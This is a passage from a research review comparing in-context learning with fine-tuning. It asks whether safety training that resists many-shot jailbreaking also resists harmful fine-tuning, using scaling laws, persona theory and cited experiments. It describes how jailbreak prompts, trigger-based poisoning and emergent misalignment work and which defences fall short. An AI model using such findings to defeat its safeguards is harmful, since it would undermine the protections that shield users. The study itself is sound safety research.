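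Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, replied that training on the examples one after another, as Dai and colleagues had done, easily avoids the problem. This answers the formal argument, because the result of such training depends on the order of the examples. But it doesn't fully explain the measurements, because Shen and colleagues also tested two common training methods that can be sensitive to order, and in-context learning was considerably more sensitive than either.

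Newer models are still sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. In *Order Matters* (2025), reordering the same examples affected results almost as much as replacing them with different ones, with an average sensitivity of 0.0197 for order and 0.0225 for the choice of examples. Larger models were generally a little more stable. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) found a strong recency effect, with later examples having more influence on whether a model complied with a harmful request. Training on examples one by one can also favour the most recent, so a recency effect doesn't rule out that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning. A large difference in the size of the effect between the two would be better evidence against a resemblance.

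Deutch and colleagues raised a more serious problem for the original evidence. They repeated Dai and colleagues' similarity measurements on a network with random weights, which can't learn in context. Its attention outputs scored about as high as the trained model's, and sometimes higher. On one set of film reviews, the random network scored 0.09 and the trained one 0.05. On a second measure, which compared changes in where the model attends, the trained model scored higher on some tasks and about the same on others.

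The original measure was also flawed. Dai and colleagues rescaled the attention outputs to the same length before subtracting the output without examples, so part of that shared output remained in both results. Deutch and colleagues showed that two unrelated random changes of a suitable size would then score 0.25, more than either average Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

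Another difference is that when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In ordinary fine-tuning, the change to each layer also depends on later layers, because the error signal travels back from the output. Deutch and colleagues tried a form of gradient descent in which each layer learns from its own provisional prediction. It resembled in-context learning more closely than ordinary gradient descent did, but the average similarity was still low, at 0.167, and they could not rule out that the improvement came from side effects such as larger updates.

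Comparing the models' outputs leads to a similar conclusion, with some complications. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on up to eight examples and compared its ten most probable next tokens with those of the prompted model. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts that gave the same examples in different orders. But fine-tuned models also differed greatly from one another when the learning rate and the amount of training changed. If fine-tuning has no single typical result, a poor match between one fine-tuned model and a prompted one is less surprising.

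A prompt can also convey much more than a gradient step on the same text. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) asked a Llama model with 1 billion weights questions about a short passage. The model answered 87.7% correctly with the passage in the prompt, but 47.3% after one gradient step on the passage instead. The researchers then trained the model so that a gradient step would have the same effect as a prompt, and the best version reached 72.0%. This experiment tested the recall of facts, though, and a tendency to answer harmful requests may be easier to instil in one step.

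The resemblance may depend on how much the model has learned. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of prior knowledge by inventing languages, each a set of strings of symbols that follow a grammar. They gave 18 models between 1 and 1,024 strings, either in the prompt or as training data, and measured the probabilities each model then gave to new strings. The two methods produced similar probabilities when the models had only partly learned a language, but the probabilities diverged as the models became more proficient. Fine-tuning also worked about equally well across models and choices of symbols, while the success of in-context learning varied with both. Learning a grammar is very different from learning to give harmful advice, but if the result carries over to misalignment, a few bad examples might have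 similar effects in a prompt and in training, and the similarity might fade as the number of examples grows.

At least in simple cases, the way models use examples in a prompt looks more like looking up an answer than like training. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested three models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, on sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones. At each label, the model stores the label together with the type of sentence before it. Given a new sentence, later parts of the model find the stored entries of the same type and copy their labels. This happens only if some label has appeared more than once. Gao and Gao confirmed that these steps cause the answer by swapping internal activations between nearly identical prompts.

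A lookup of this kind still uses keys and values, so it doesn't contradict the algebra of attention. It differs from gradient descent because it stores the label whether or not the model would have predicted it, whereas a training step depends on the error and changes little when the model already gets the example right. Gao and Gao studied only sentence labelling with up to a dozen examples, and longer answers to harmful questions may work differently.

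Harmless examples can affect safety differently in a prompt than in fine-tuning. Dai and Patel wrote prompts that mixed ordinary requests and helpful answers with harmful requests and compliant answers. Adding harmless examples made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B less likely to comply with a harmful request at the end of the prompt. Harmless fine-tuning often has the opposite effect. *Beyond Safe Data*, for example, found that training on school mathematics weakened refusals. The two studies used different models and examples, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a difference in direction is harder to reconcile with implicit gradient descent than a difference in strength. The difference did not appear in a version of OLMo that had gone through supervised training but not yet preference training. In that model, harmless examples in the prompt increased harmful compliance, much as harmless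 fine-tuning can.

### What the strong version predicts

According to the strong version of this explanation, examples in a prompt have the same effect on a model as fine-tuning on them. The two methods would then differ mainly in the amount needed. A certain number of shots would have the same effect as a certain number of training steps, and safety training would increase how many of each it takes to misalign the model.

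Let S be the number of shots that produce a set rate of misbehaviour, and T the number of training steps that do the same. Under the strong version, S rises with T along a fixed curve, but the curve need not be a straight line, and misbehaviour under many-shot prompting follows a power law in the number of shots. A large gain in resistance to prompting could therefore go with a small gain in resistance to fine-tuning. Safety training that raises S and leaves T unchanged, or the reverse, would count against the strong version. So would a pair of models that need the same number of shots but clearly different amounts of fine-tuning, since a rising curve can't pass through both points.

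The clearest case so far is the model with safety reflections in *Beyond Safe Data*. It became more resistant to prompt attacks, but little or no more resistant to attacker-controlled fine-tuning. This counts against the strong version, with two reservations. *Beyond Safe Data* tested only one amount of harmful fine-tuning, so it could have missed a delay in the fine-tuning's effect. The prompt attacks also did not consist of examples, so a theory about learning from examples hardly applies to them.

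In another case, Dai and Patel found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b remained largely resistant with up to 128 examples in its prompt. But when Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the same model for harmful answers, it began giving such answers to most of their disguised requests. The results aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different requests and reinforcement learning differs from training on fixed examples. Still, they show that a model can strongly resist examples in a prompt and yet be trained to give harmful answers.

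In experiments by Dai and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, a few examples usually did more in a prompt than in training, so fine-tuning does not overcome safety training by getting more out of each example. When Shen and colleagues used 512 training examples instead of 8, accuracy on a news-classification task rose from 42% to 69%. On a dose account, fine-tuning overcomes safety training because it can use more examples and repeat them, while a prompt has limited room. This may be part of the answer, but it only explains why fine-tuning can succeed where prompting fails. It does not explain why a particular kind of safety training would improve resistance to only one of them.

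### Why resistance might not carry over

Even if prompting closely resembled fine-tuning, resistance to one would not necessarily carry over to the other. The size of the patch depends on δ, the shift that the examples cause. Suppose safety training teaches a model to give harmful examples little attention, so that δ in the earlier calculation falls from (0, 1) to (0, 0.1). The patch shrinks tenfold, from [[0, 0], [1, 0]] to [[0, 0], [0.1, 0]], and the model needs a much stronger prompt to misbehave. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on δ, so someone who fine-tunes the weights can make the original change directly, and it works as well as it did before the safety training.

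In von Oswald and colleagues' terms, such a model has a lower learning rate for examples in its prompt. Their experiments show that a transformer acquires this rate in training, because the rate is part of the attention weights. Later training could presumably change it for some kinds of example and not others.

Dai and Patel's comparison of OLMo at different stages of training suggests that something like this happens in practice. After supervised training alone, harmless examples of helpful answers made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. After preference training, this effect disappeared. Preference training had therefore changed both how the model used the examples and how willing it was to give harmful answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's resistance to misalignment by fine-tuning changed too.

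If safety training can change how many training steps a shot is equivalent to, the curve relating S to T is no longer fixed. The explanation is then compatible with a gap of any size and no longer predicts that resistance will carry over. To predict anything, it would need a separate account of when safety training weakens the influence of examples and when it makes the harmful answer itself harder to elicit.

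### What a weaker version can still explain

Deutch and colleagues distinguish the strong claim, that in-context learning mimics fine-tuning of the whole model, from a weaker one, that the model carries out gradient descent on some small function within itself. They direct their objections at the strong claim. Von Oswald and colleagues' results with small transformers support the weaker one, at least for regression. But if that function is only a simple rule linking inputs to outputs, the way the model learns it in context is weak evidence of how the full set of weights will respond to training.

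Another weaker version is based on attempts to turn a prompt into one lasting weight change. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) combined the patches for many inputs into a single patch that approximates them all. They tested it on a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights.

| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with patched weights and no prompt |
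|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |

The patch also worked for a change in style. When the model had to rewrite toxic comments politely, toxicity fell from 90.5% to 6.7% with the prompt and to 6.2% with the patch, although the patched model preserved the meaning less well. The method was less reliable with facts, and its performance on the invented pairs dropped sharply when the questions were worded differently from those used to compute the patch. A general way of behaving may therefore be easier to move from a prompt into the weights than a set of facts. This is relevant to misalignment, which is closer to a way of behaving.

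If this holds more widely, then whenever a prompt can make a model misbehave, some fairly simple change to the weights can probably make it misbehave in much the same way without the prompt. A model with low prompt resistance would therefore be difficult to give high weight resistance, at least against someone who can change the weights freely. High prompt resistance would not imply high weight resistance, because many weight changes don't correspond to any prompt that the model would respond to. This version of the explanation allows safety training to raise prompt resistance alone, as in the top right-hand cell of the table of four outcomes. It would less easily explain training that made every kind of weight change harder but left the old prompts just as effective.

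The weaker version can also account for some of the similarities between prompting and fine-tuning. Both can produce emergent misalignment, as we would expect if bad examples push the model in roughly the same direction each time. Other explanations also account for this, including the idea that both methods make the same persona more likely. Controlled comparisons of how models generalize from the same examples in a prompt and in training test more directly how far the similarity extends.

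## How misbehaviour grows with the number of examples in a prompt

Adding bad examples to a prompt often makes a model more likely to misbehave, and researchers have found formulas that describe how quickly this happens. The formulas separate two things that safety training might change: how unlikely a bad answer is to begin with, and how much the model learns from each bad example. The difference matters for long prompts, because if training doesn't change how much the model learns from each example, enough examples will eventually make it misbehave. The difference may matter for fine-tuning too, though there is much less evidence for this.

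### A power law for harmful examples

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled prompts with up to 256 invented conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, and then asked a new harmful question. When they asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 for help with deception, it gave harmful answers 0.4% of the time after one example, 5.9% after 16, 18.4% after 32 and 72.7% after 205. On yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits, about 128 examples led all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to give the psychopathic answer almost every time.

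Because percentages like these reveal little while harmful answers are rare, Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer. For n shots, the average followed a power law:

negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

C is the intercept, α is the exponent, and K is a floor that the value approaches as the prompt gets longer. If K is zero, the law is a straight line on log-log axes, with C setting the line's height and α its downward slope. Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how unlikely a harmful answer is with no shots, but strictly, when K is zero, C is the value at one shot, because the formula has no finite value at n = 0.

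Suppose we say that a model has given way when the negative log-likelihood falls to a threshold L. If K is zero, the number of shots this takes is

n* = (C/L)^(1/α)

With L = 1, the harmful answer has a typical probability of about 37%. The table shows how the number of shots depends on C, α and K.

| C | α | K | Shots needed to reach L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
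| 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 or more | No number is enough |

The attack needs 4 times as many shots if the intercept doubles, and 64 times as many if the exponent halves. A higher intercept can protect a model that accepts only short prompts, but an attacker can still overcome it with a long enough prompt. Only a high enough floor or an exponent of zero would stop the attack at every prompt length.

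### What safety training changed in 2024

Anil and colleagues measured the curve during their models' ordinary safety training, which included supervised and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose, but the exponent did not fall and K hardly changed. They then trained models specifically to respond well after up to ten harmful examples, and tested them with up to 30. Harmful answers again became less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but each further example still weakened the protection at about the same rate as before.

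An attacker can also lower the intercept. In one set of tests, combining many-shot prompting with another jailbreak made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length. In the worked example, a second jailbreak that halved C would cancel a round of safety training that had doubled it. Changing the speaker labels in the invented conversation also shifted the intercept but had little effect on the exponent.

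Performance on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, also followed power laws. Anil and colleagues took this as evidence that many-shot prompting relies on the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to remove one without damaging the other.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they needed fewer shots. A larger exponent can offset much of the effect of safety training. For example, a model with C = 8 and α = 0.75 starts to misbehave after 16 shots, the same number as a model with C = 4 and α = 0.5. This pattern may not hold for every task, though. In an older family of models, Anil and colleagues could fit the results of two harmless tests, one on common misconceptions and one on school mathematics, using the same exponent for every model size. They could not do this for the psychopathy questions.

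Some defences change the prompt rather than the model. Putting a warning before and after the user's text cut the success rate of a 205-shot prompt from 61% to 2%, while adding 20 examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. Such a defence can greatly increase resistance to prompting without increasing resistance to fine-tuning, because anyone who fine-tunes a copy of the model can leave the warning out.

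These results are for models from 2023, and some newer ones, such as gpt-oss-20b in Dai and Patel's tests, are much harder to misalign with examples in a prompt. But we can't tell from a low rate of misbehaviour at one prompt length whether the intercept or the exponent has changed. With C = 64 and α = 0.5, a 100-shot prompt gives a negative log-likelihood of 6.4, or a probability of about 0.17%. A test of 200 answers would usually find no misbehaviour, yet the probability would rise to about 37% at 4,096 shots.

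### A Bayesian version of the law

A power law describes the curve but doesn't explain it. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives an alternative by assuming that a model uses the examples to infer which task it faces. The model starts with a prior probability for each task and updates these probabilities after every example. In the persona explanation, the model similarly infers a character instead of a task.

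In the simplest case there are two tasks, behaving badly and behaving well. Let ρ be the prior probability of the bad task, a the probability of a bad answer under that task, and b its probability under the good one. A further number, s, measures how much the model learns from each shot. After n shots, the odds in favour of the bad task are

odds = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (a/b)^(sn)

If w is the probability that corresponds to these odds, the chance of a bad answer is wa + (1 − w)b.

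If a = 0.8, b = 0.05 and s = 0.25, then (a/b)^s = 2, so each shot doubles the odds. If they start at 1 to 256, they are even after 8 shots, and the chance of a bad answer is then 42.5%. If safety training lowers the starting odds to 1 to 65,536 and changes nothing else, the whole curve shifts 8 shots to the right. The odds are even after 16 shots, and with more shots the chance of a bad answer still climbs towards 80%.

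The two laws therefore predict different benefits from the same kind of safety training. Under the Bayesian law, each further 256-fold cut in the odds adds eight to the number of shots needed in this example. Under the power law, each doubling of the intercept multiplies the number of shots needed, so it adds more shots than the previous doubling did.

Neither law clearly fits the data better. For small models trained on artificial data, Arora and colleagues fitted each law to the first 5% of the curve and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian law had an average error of 0.049 and the power law 0.062. When they fitted the whole curve, the laws did about equally well. The laws also did about equally well on seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 and 405 billion weights, where most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown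 that language models are Bayesian learners.

The parameters still help describe what training changes. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction tuning, using harmful requests and three sets of questions about undesirable personality traits. The tuned model had a lower prior for the bad behaviour but could still pick it up from context, and with enough examples its estimated probability of the bad task approached one. This result agrees with the higher intercept and unchanged exponent that Anil and colleagues found, though it comes from a single pair of models.

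Experiments with artificial data suggest that the pattern depends on the amount and type of training. Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on strings of symbols from five different random processes. Given some examples, a model with enough layers could continue the process that produced them. They then fine-tuned the models on one process, as a stand-in for safety training, and checked whether prompts could still elicit the other four.

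Light fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, and examples could still bring back the other processes. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered the probability the models gave to correct continuations of those processes, so the models had lost some of the knowledge that examples would otherwise have brought out. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to shift their priors. Preference training damaged the models' knowledge of all five processes, including the favoured one. It also changed the shape of the curve, and all the laws fitted it less well as training continued.

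Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change only the prior in real models because it uses far less computing power than pre-training. If so, the exponent resisted change in the 2024 results because developers trained their models lightly, and heavier training might change it. Heavier training has a possible drawback, since in the artificial experiments it removed knowledge as well as a tendency.

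### Can targeted training flatten the curve?

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reported a different result a year after the original study. Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on prompts that were full of bad examples but ended with a suitable answer. When the examples showed an assistant insulting the user, this training changed the slope of the curve from −0.013 to 0.001, which is practically flat. With 48 such examples in the prompt, AI judges rated 3% to 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97% to 100% of the fine-tuned model's.

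Training had less effect on one set of harmful questions, where a slope of −0.011 remained. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would start to work on these questions at around 256 shots, which would need a prompt about four times as long as the model could accept. Training had therefore considerably raised the number of shots the attack needed, but had not removed the vulnerability.

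The two studies of targeted training differ in several ways.

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Bad examples per training prompt | Up to 10 | 8 to 65 for insults, 8 to 49 for harmful questions |
| Bad examples per test prompt | Up to 30 | Up to 48 |
| Training data | Good final answers after harmless and harmful examples | Good final answers after harmful examples, half with unfamiliar speaker labels, plus ordinary conversations and number puzzles |
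| Context limit | Room for hundreds of shots | 8,192 tokens, or about 48 shots |
| Result | Higher intercept, similar exponent | Flatter slope, sometimes close to zero |

The results probably differ partly because of the length of the training prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery tested their model on prompt lengths used in its training, while Anil and colleagues tested theirs on prompts up to three times longer than those used in training. A model might learn to disregard 40 bad examples without learning to disregard 400. But prompt length is probably not the whole explanation, because Anil and colleagues did not report any flattening over the first ten examples either.

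Ackerman and Panickssery give more weight to the unfamiliar speaker labels. They write that the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set without the labels. The varied labels may have taught the model to disregard a pattern of bad behaviour however the prompt presents it.

The size of the model could matter too. Anil and colleagues found that smaller models learn more slowly from context on many tasks. If that holds here, an 8-billion-parameter model's misbehaviour would rise more slowly with the number of examples even before the training, leaving less of a rise for the training to reduce. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the original model resisted some prompts with unfamiliar labels only because it could not follow them. But the training did not simply destroy in-context learning, since the model still learned an unrelated task from up to 64 examples as well as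 before. It also refused fewer harmless requests.

The context limit doesn't explain the disagreement, since Anil and colleagues tested their targeted training on even fewer examples. But neither study shows how such training holds up against hundreds of examples. For now, the unchanged exponent seems specific to particular training methods rather than a fixed property of language models.

In another version of the experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict some of the bad answers inside the prompts, hoping it would learn to separate the invented assistant from itself. Misbehaviour then rose much less with the number of examples, but they abandoned the method because the model might also be learning the bad behaviour. If it was, the same training could make a model more resistant to prompts while changing its weights in ways that make misbehaviour more likely.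 They tested only prompts, so their results don't show whether this happens.

### Does a higher intercept also protect against fine-tuning?

Attacks by prompting and by fine-tuning start from the same model, so a given bad answer has the same negative log-likelihood before the attacker adds any examples or takes any training steps. Safety training that raises this value therefore raises the starting point for both attacks. The number of extra examples or steps the attacker then needs depends on how quickly each attack lowers the value.

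A simple model shows how the two could differ. Suppose one adjustable number, z, sets the probability of the bad answer through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and each training step raises z by η(1 − p), where η is the learning rate. While p is tiny, each step lowers the negative log-likelihood by about η. With η = 0.5, lowering it from 4 to 1 takes 8 steps, and from 8 to 1 takes 16. In the power-law example, raising C from 4 to 8 increased the number of shots from 16 to 64. The same safety training could therefore quadruple the shots needed but only double the steps. A real model uses the same weights for many questions, so its training curve could look quite different.

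Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that harmful shots and harmful training examples have equivalent effects. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, they argue for this using a version of implicit gradient descent. They recorded two models' activations for a fixed harmful question while increasing the number of harmful shots from 1 to 16. The activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones.

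That measurement concerns only prompts. Chen and colleagues connect it to fine-tuning through a derivation that defines the activations after prompting as those a gradient step would produce, then approximates the step's effect. The derivation therefore assumes that prompting is equivalent to a gradient step instead of proving it. The step also averages over the examples, so it doesn't by itself explain why adding more examples of the same kind should have a larger effect.

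On harmless tasks, accuracy can rise with the number of examples in a similar way whether the examples are placed in a prompt or used for fine-tuning. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), four examples gave 77.7% accuracy in a prompt and 70.4% after low-rank fine-tuning. With 16 examples the figures were 89.3% and 87.9%, and with 32 they were 89.6% and 89.8%. But no safety training opposed either method, so these results can't show whether such training would shift both curves equally.

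### How misbehaviour grows with harmful fine-tuning

*Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) found that harmful answers became steadily more common as the number of harmful fine-tuning examples rose, passing 50% at 1,500 examples for every model and dataset. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers in three models from 1.5%, 12.1% and 23.6% to at least 98.5%. The rates had levelled off by that point, so the result can't show whether the models that started out safer had needed more examples.

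Kaplan (2026) produced a more detailed curve in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied how many were subtly harmful. He then asked the model unrelated questions to test whether it would seek more resources or influence than its task required. The table shows how many percentage points the share of acceptable answers fell, compared with a model trained only on correct advice.

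| Harmful training examples | 1,500 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 5,400 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Reasoning before answering | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

With the same weights, misbehaviour rises fairly steadily in one row and shows something close to a threshold in the other. A study that tested the model only with reasoning on would greatly overestimate its weight resistance. Kaplan's curves also show rates of behaviour, so they don't provide an intercept and exponent to compare with those of Anil and colleagues.

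The number of examples is an imperfect measure of dose. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one 5% subset of a harmful dataset produced 20% misalignment, while another subset of the same size produced as much as 60%. The fall in training loss may be a better measure. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that emergent misalignment usually rose logarithmically as this loss fell. The loss is an average negative log-likelihood, so it is closer to the quantity the power law describes.

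Harmless examples can strengthen refusals when they appear in a prompt but weaken them when used for training. Training Kaplan's model on correct medical advice alone lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points when it answered directly. Harmless examples may matter less when harmful ones are also present. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested training that made a model comply only when a request contained a secret trigger. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of harmful examples. The trigger may have kept the harmful and harmless examples separate, so the result might not apply to broader misbehaviour.

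### Does safer behaviour at the start mean slower change?

None of these studies measured the fine-tuning curve both before and after safety training that raised the intercept, but two lines of evidence suggest that safer initial behaviour doesn't guarantee much protection against fine-tuning.

RepNoise is a defence that developers apply before release to make harmful fine-tuning harder. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) compared it with ordinary safety training, using fine-tuning datasets that mixed harmful and harmless examples in fixed proportions. RepNoise did not increase resistance to harmful fine-tuning in this comparison. With 1,000 examples, 29.9% of answers were harmful with RepNoise and 16.2% without it. With 2,500 examples, the figures were 68.1% and 63.2%.

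*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why alignment is fragile. It compares a model's training datasets to springs. Pre-training uses far more data than alignment, so it acts as the stiffer spring. When further training disturbs the model, most of the change is in its fit to the smaller alignment dataset. The paper also reports that more deeply aligned models reverted faster under reverse fine-tuning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes these experiments as showing that models trained on more aligned data behaved better at first but deteriorated faster.

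A safer model that deteriorates faster doesn't necessarily have lower weight resistance, because it also starts further from misbehaving. In the simple model above, raising the starting value from 4 to 8 doubled the number of steps from 8 to 16. If the safer model also changed twice as much at each step, it would need only 8 steps again. The theory is only a rough guide, since its main theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all the data together, whereas real fine-tuning happens after the other training.

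Studies of model size allow an indirect comparison of resistance to prompting and to fine-tuning. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a review of how risks change as models grow, lists findings that larger models misbehave after fewer harmful examples in a prompt and are also more susceptible to harmful data in fine-tuning. Both could follow from larger models being better learners in general. The two kinds of resistance would then be correlated across model sizes, but this wouldn't show that safety training changes them together. The review also cites a study that found no relation between size and jailbreak resistance within model families.

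Kaplan tested prompting and fine-tuning on the same model with the same data. He put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt of the original Qwen model, with reasoning on, and found no measurable change in its behaviour. Fine-tuning on 4,500 harmful examples also had no measurable effect with reasoning on, so this result does not show that the model resists prompting more than fine-tuning. He did not repeat the prompt test with reasoning off, where fine-tuning had its largest effects.

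The model did react to the examples. It left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it reached its length limit while still reasoning, but with correct examples it answered them all. On 75% of questions, its reasoning included mentions of being tested, compared with 39% when the examples were correct. The model may have resisted the pattern because it recognized the prompt as suspicious. Such recognition might not protect a model against fine-tuning, and the same goes for training that makes a model pay little attention to harmful examples.

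## Prompts as evidence about which persona to adopt

On the persona account, a model treats its prompt as evidence about which character it is writing, and answers as that character would. A bad example in the prompt may therefore affect the model partly through what it suggests about the assistant that gave the bad answer. Researchers have turned this idea into an equation that predicts how many bad examples it takes to change a model's behaviour. The equation also shows how safety training could make a model resist misalignment by prompting but not by fine-tuning.

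### What the persona selection model claims

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the persona selection model in February 2026 and credit others with the underlying ideas. To predict the next words of a novel or a forum thread, a language model has to represent the people in it. Pre-training therefore teaches it a range of characters, including many possible versions of the Assistant, the character that replies to users. Some versions are helpful, and others are rude or manipulative.

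Later training acts as evidence about which version is the right one. When a training example shows the Assistant giving a certain answer, versions that would have given that answer become more likely and the others less likely. Training never narrows the range to a single character, so the text of a conversation can still change how likely each version is. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaking this way, as "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests".

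The theory allows for a model to learn new skills after pre-training, behave differently in different contexts, and sometimes drop out of character. When users ask some models to repeat one word many times, for instance, the output eventually turns into text that resembles pre-training data. According to *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), the theory also doesn't predict how coherent a persona produced by fine-tuning will be, or whether that persona will account for everything the model does. Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure how complete the explanation is and whether it will still hold as developers put more computing power into the later stages of training.

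Some jailbreaks don't work by giving the model evidence about a character. Automated searches can find near-meaningless strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that these strings exploit flaws in how the model simulates the Assistant. The persona account therefore explains little about resistance to this kind of prompt.

There is some direct evidence that later training selects from characters a model already has. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona directions at different points in pre-training. These are directions in a model's activations along which a persona's traits become stronger or weaker. Directions from early in pre-training could still change the finished assistant's behaviour. Later training may select bad characters in the same way, since *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with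 Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked persona features that harmful fine-tuning amplifies to stories about villains in web text.

### The belief-updating equation

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put the idea into mathematical form. They consider two possibilities, that the model should act as a certain persona or that it should not. Bayes' rule then gives

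log posterior odds = log prior odds + evidence from the prompt

The prior odds are the persona's odds before the model sees any examples. The evidence is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the examples if the persona is the right one divided by their probability if it isn't.

The Bayesian scaling law assumes that every example counts equally, so evidence grows in proportion to the number of shots, N. Bigelow and colleagues instead let later shots count for less, so evidence grows as N^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1. A larger α means that extra shots add less evidence, unlike the exponent in the power law for many-shot prompting, where a larger value means that extra shots have more effect.

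The equation also covers activation steering, a way of controlling a model by adding a persona direction to its activations as it runs. Bigelow and colleagues argue that steering shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, and so acts like a change in the prior. The full equation is

log odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log prior odds, m is the strength of the steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ sets how much evidence the shots provide. The probability of the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)).

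Suppose b = −8, so the odds of a bad persona are about 1 to 3,000, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the evidence is then the square root of the number of shots.

| Shots | Evidence | Log odds | Probability of the bad persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 4 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 36 | 6 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 64 | 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 144 | 12 | 4 | 98.2% |

The evidence builds up smoothly, with each shot adding less than the one before. The behaviour still seems to switch suddenly, because the same change in log odds shifts the probability much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

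The number of shots at which the odds are even is

N* = (−(b + am)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

which is 64 in this example. Steering that adds 4 to the log odds lowers it to 16, and steering that subtracts 4 raises it to 144. The effects of steering and examples add up in log odds but not in probability. At 16 shots, the steering that adds 4 raises the probability of the bad persona from 1.8% to 50%. At 144 shots, the same steering raises it only from 98.2% to 99.97%.

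### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using five sets of 1,000 statements, one set for each persona. Three personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, and the other two held that morality is an illusion or that life has no meaning. The model had to say whether it would make each statement. Half the answers that matched the persona were "yes" and half were "no", so the model couldn't match the persona by always giving the same answer. Prompts contained up to 128 examples.

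For each dataset, the researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's average behaviour at some steering strengths and then predicted its behaviour at the others. The predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across the five datasets. For the number of shots needed for even odds, the correlation was 0.97.

These figures are good evidence that examples and steering combine as the equation describes. They are weaker evidence that it could predict the resistance of a new model, because each prediction was for a model and dataset for which the researchers had already estimated the equation's four parameters. The equation holds only for moderate steering, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. All three models with reported results were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights.

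A good fit to the equation doesn't show that the model is selecting a persona, either. The equation describes how a model chooses between any two hypotheses, and Bigelow and colleagues obtained similar results on a task with no persona. In that task, the model had to work out from examples that the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences had swapped meanings. Evidence for personas in particular has to come from cases where examples of one kind of behaviour lead the model to produce other behaviour that the same character would show.

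### Broad misalignment from 16 examples

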